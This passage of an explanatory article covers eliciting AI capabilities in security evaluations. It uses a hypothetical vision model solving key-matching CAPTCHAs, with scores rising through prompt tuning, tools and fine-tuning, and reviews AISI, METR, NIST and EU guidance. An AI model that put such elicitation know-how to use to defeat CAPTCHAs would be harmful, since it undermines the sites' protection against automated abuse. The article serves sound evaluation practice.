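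The sub-step tests indicate that most of the remaining failures come from choosing the wrong key. When told which key is different, the model clicks it 92% of the time. When given the centres, it chooses the right key 65% of the time. If choosing and clicking fail independently, the model should solve 0.65 × 0.92, or about 60%, of the puzzles, which is what the evaluator found.

The magnifying tool doesn't choose a key, so the rise to 81% suggests that many of the teeth were too small for the model to compare.

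Suppose the trained model scores 63% on pictures of screws, up from 58% before training. Most of what it learned would then be specific to keys. That doesn't matter to an attacker who only faces pictures of keys, but it is evidence against the idea that training brought out a general ability to find the odd one out.

For the final prompt-only score, the evaluator runs the fraction prompt on 200 new puzzles, and the model solves 59% (95% interval 52–66%). The evaluator can now report that, with the best prompt found, the model solves more than half of these puzzles and chooses the wrong key in about a third. If the site allows three attempts at new puzzles, the model has about a 93% chance of passing, compared with the 12% implied by the original score of 4%.

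### Matching the prompt to the purpose

Each score for the keys could be right for some purpose. A casual attacker might paste a screenshot and the page's instruction into a chatbot. To model that attacker, the evaluator should use the direct prompt, or one obvious rewrite, with the service's default settings. The 4% is a fair estimate if the attacker also submits the answers without repairing them.

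A determined attacker would look for a better prompt, so the 59% score is more relevant. If the attacker can also write software, the evaluator should add tools and report 81%. If the model's weights are public, the evaluator should include training and report 95%. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025, suggests describing attackers by their technical skill, subject knowledge and computing resources. An evaluator could turn each description into a fixed limit on model calls and working hours.

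Prompt tuning is cheap. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* reports spending about $800 on 141 optimisation runs and 24 baseline evaluations, or less than $6 per optimisation run. Images may cost more to process than chess positions in text, but someone who expects to solve thousands of CAPTCHAs could afford even ten times that price. A test that allows only one prompt would therefore underestimate many attackers with modest budgets.

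An evaluator testing a deployed defender should use the exact prompt and settings it runs with. If testing turns up a better prompt, the evaluator can recommend it to the operator, but its score doesn't describe the deployed system until the operator adopts that prompt. To find out whether the model could ever do the job, the evaluator should tune the prompt first.

### Equal prompts or equal tuning effort

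Evaluators can compare models by giving them all the same prompt or by spending equal effort tuning a prompt for each. A shared prompt takes little work and is easy to reproduce. It shows what to expect from swapping models without changing anything else, but not which model is more capable.

Tuning prompts can change model rankings considerably. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) compared rankings before and after prompt optimisation using Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that switch. The average was below 0.5, so, ignoring ties, more than a quarter of the pairs switched, though some of those pairs may have had almost equal scores. The effect varied by task, and tuning made very little difference on one that involved routing requests to a digital assistant. In the chess study, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite overtook two models that had started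 ahead of it.

Comparing a model that has a tuned prompt with rivals that keep their defaults is worse than either of these. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) simulated this on a leaderboard for embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers. Giving one model its best prompt changed the rankings meaningfully. A company that has spent months tuning prompts for its own model could produce the same distortion without intending to.

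Equal effort is fairer for comparing capability but harder to define. The same number of model calls can cost ten times as much on one model as on another, and a slow model may need many more hours. The search method can also favour one model over another. For example, a comparison on the skin tone task that used only GEPA would have been unfair to Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which improved only with other methods. Using two search methods, with the same training puzzles and number of calls for every model, would reduce that risk.

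The International Network asks evaluators to score all outputs the same way but allows prompts to differ when the aim is to find out what each model can do. For security tests, it makes sense to publish two scores, one using the same prompt for every model and one after equal effort tuning each model's prompt. A large difference between them would indicate that the ranking depends on tuning.

### What official guidance asks for

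Official guidance on elicitation calls for much more than a handful of prompts. The AI Security Institute's protocol requires a suitable baseline, a pilot study and protection against test data leaking into the tuning. It also requires researchers to try every prompting technique that might help and to report failed attempts. METR goes further and asks for tools and at least basic fine-tuning, because an attacker may have access to both.

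In the United States, NIST has drafted voluntary guidance on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results, and it accepted comments until the end of March 2026. NIST has also launched a testing programme, which will begin with vision-language models, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The programme uses data the models haven't seen, so developers can't tune prompts on the test items, though they could still tune on similar ones.

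According to the International Network's document, evaluators should try two to five exploratory items before they start tuning, and record whether the model's safeguards were on. This record matters for CAPTCHA tests because safeguards can cause refusals. However, the document excludes adversarial testing of safeguards and the interpretation of results. It therefore gives evaluators a good way to search for better prompts, but no rule for deciding when a failed search shows a missing ability.

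The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets the most demanding standard. It applies to general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced ones, and calls for their providers to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation. Providers must match the elicitation skills of the relevant attackers and the tools that users are likely to have. The Code names prompt engineering and fine-tuning as suitable methods, and lists varying the strength of prompts as one way to show that results are sound. It also calls for enough engineers to find bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores, and describes 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

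Following the Code is voluntary, because providers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission starts enforcing the underlying rules on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). In a statement in the institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting assumed that the systemic-risk duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. The Code's specified risks include serious cyberattacks, of which CAPTCHA solving would be at most a small part. Most CAPTCHA researchers therefore have no duty to follow the Code, but its rule about matching the attacker's skills would improve their tests too.

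METR comes closest to saying when an evaluator may stop. It says that researchers should declare, at the end of an evaluation, that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. It recommends checking that declaration later, ideally by having another team try to raise the score.
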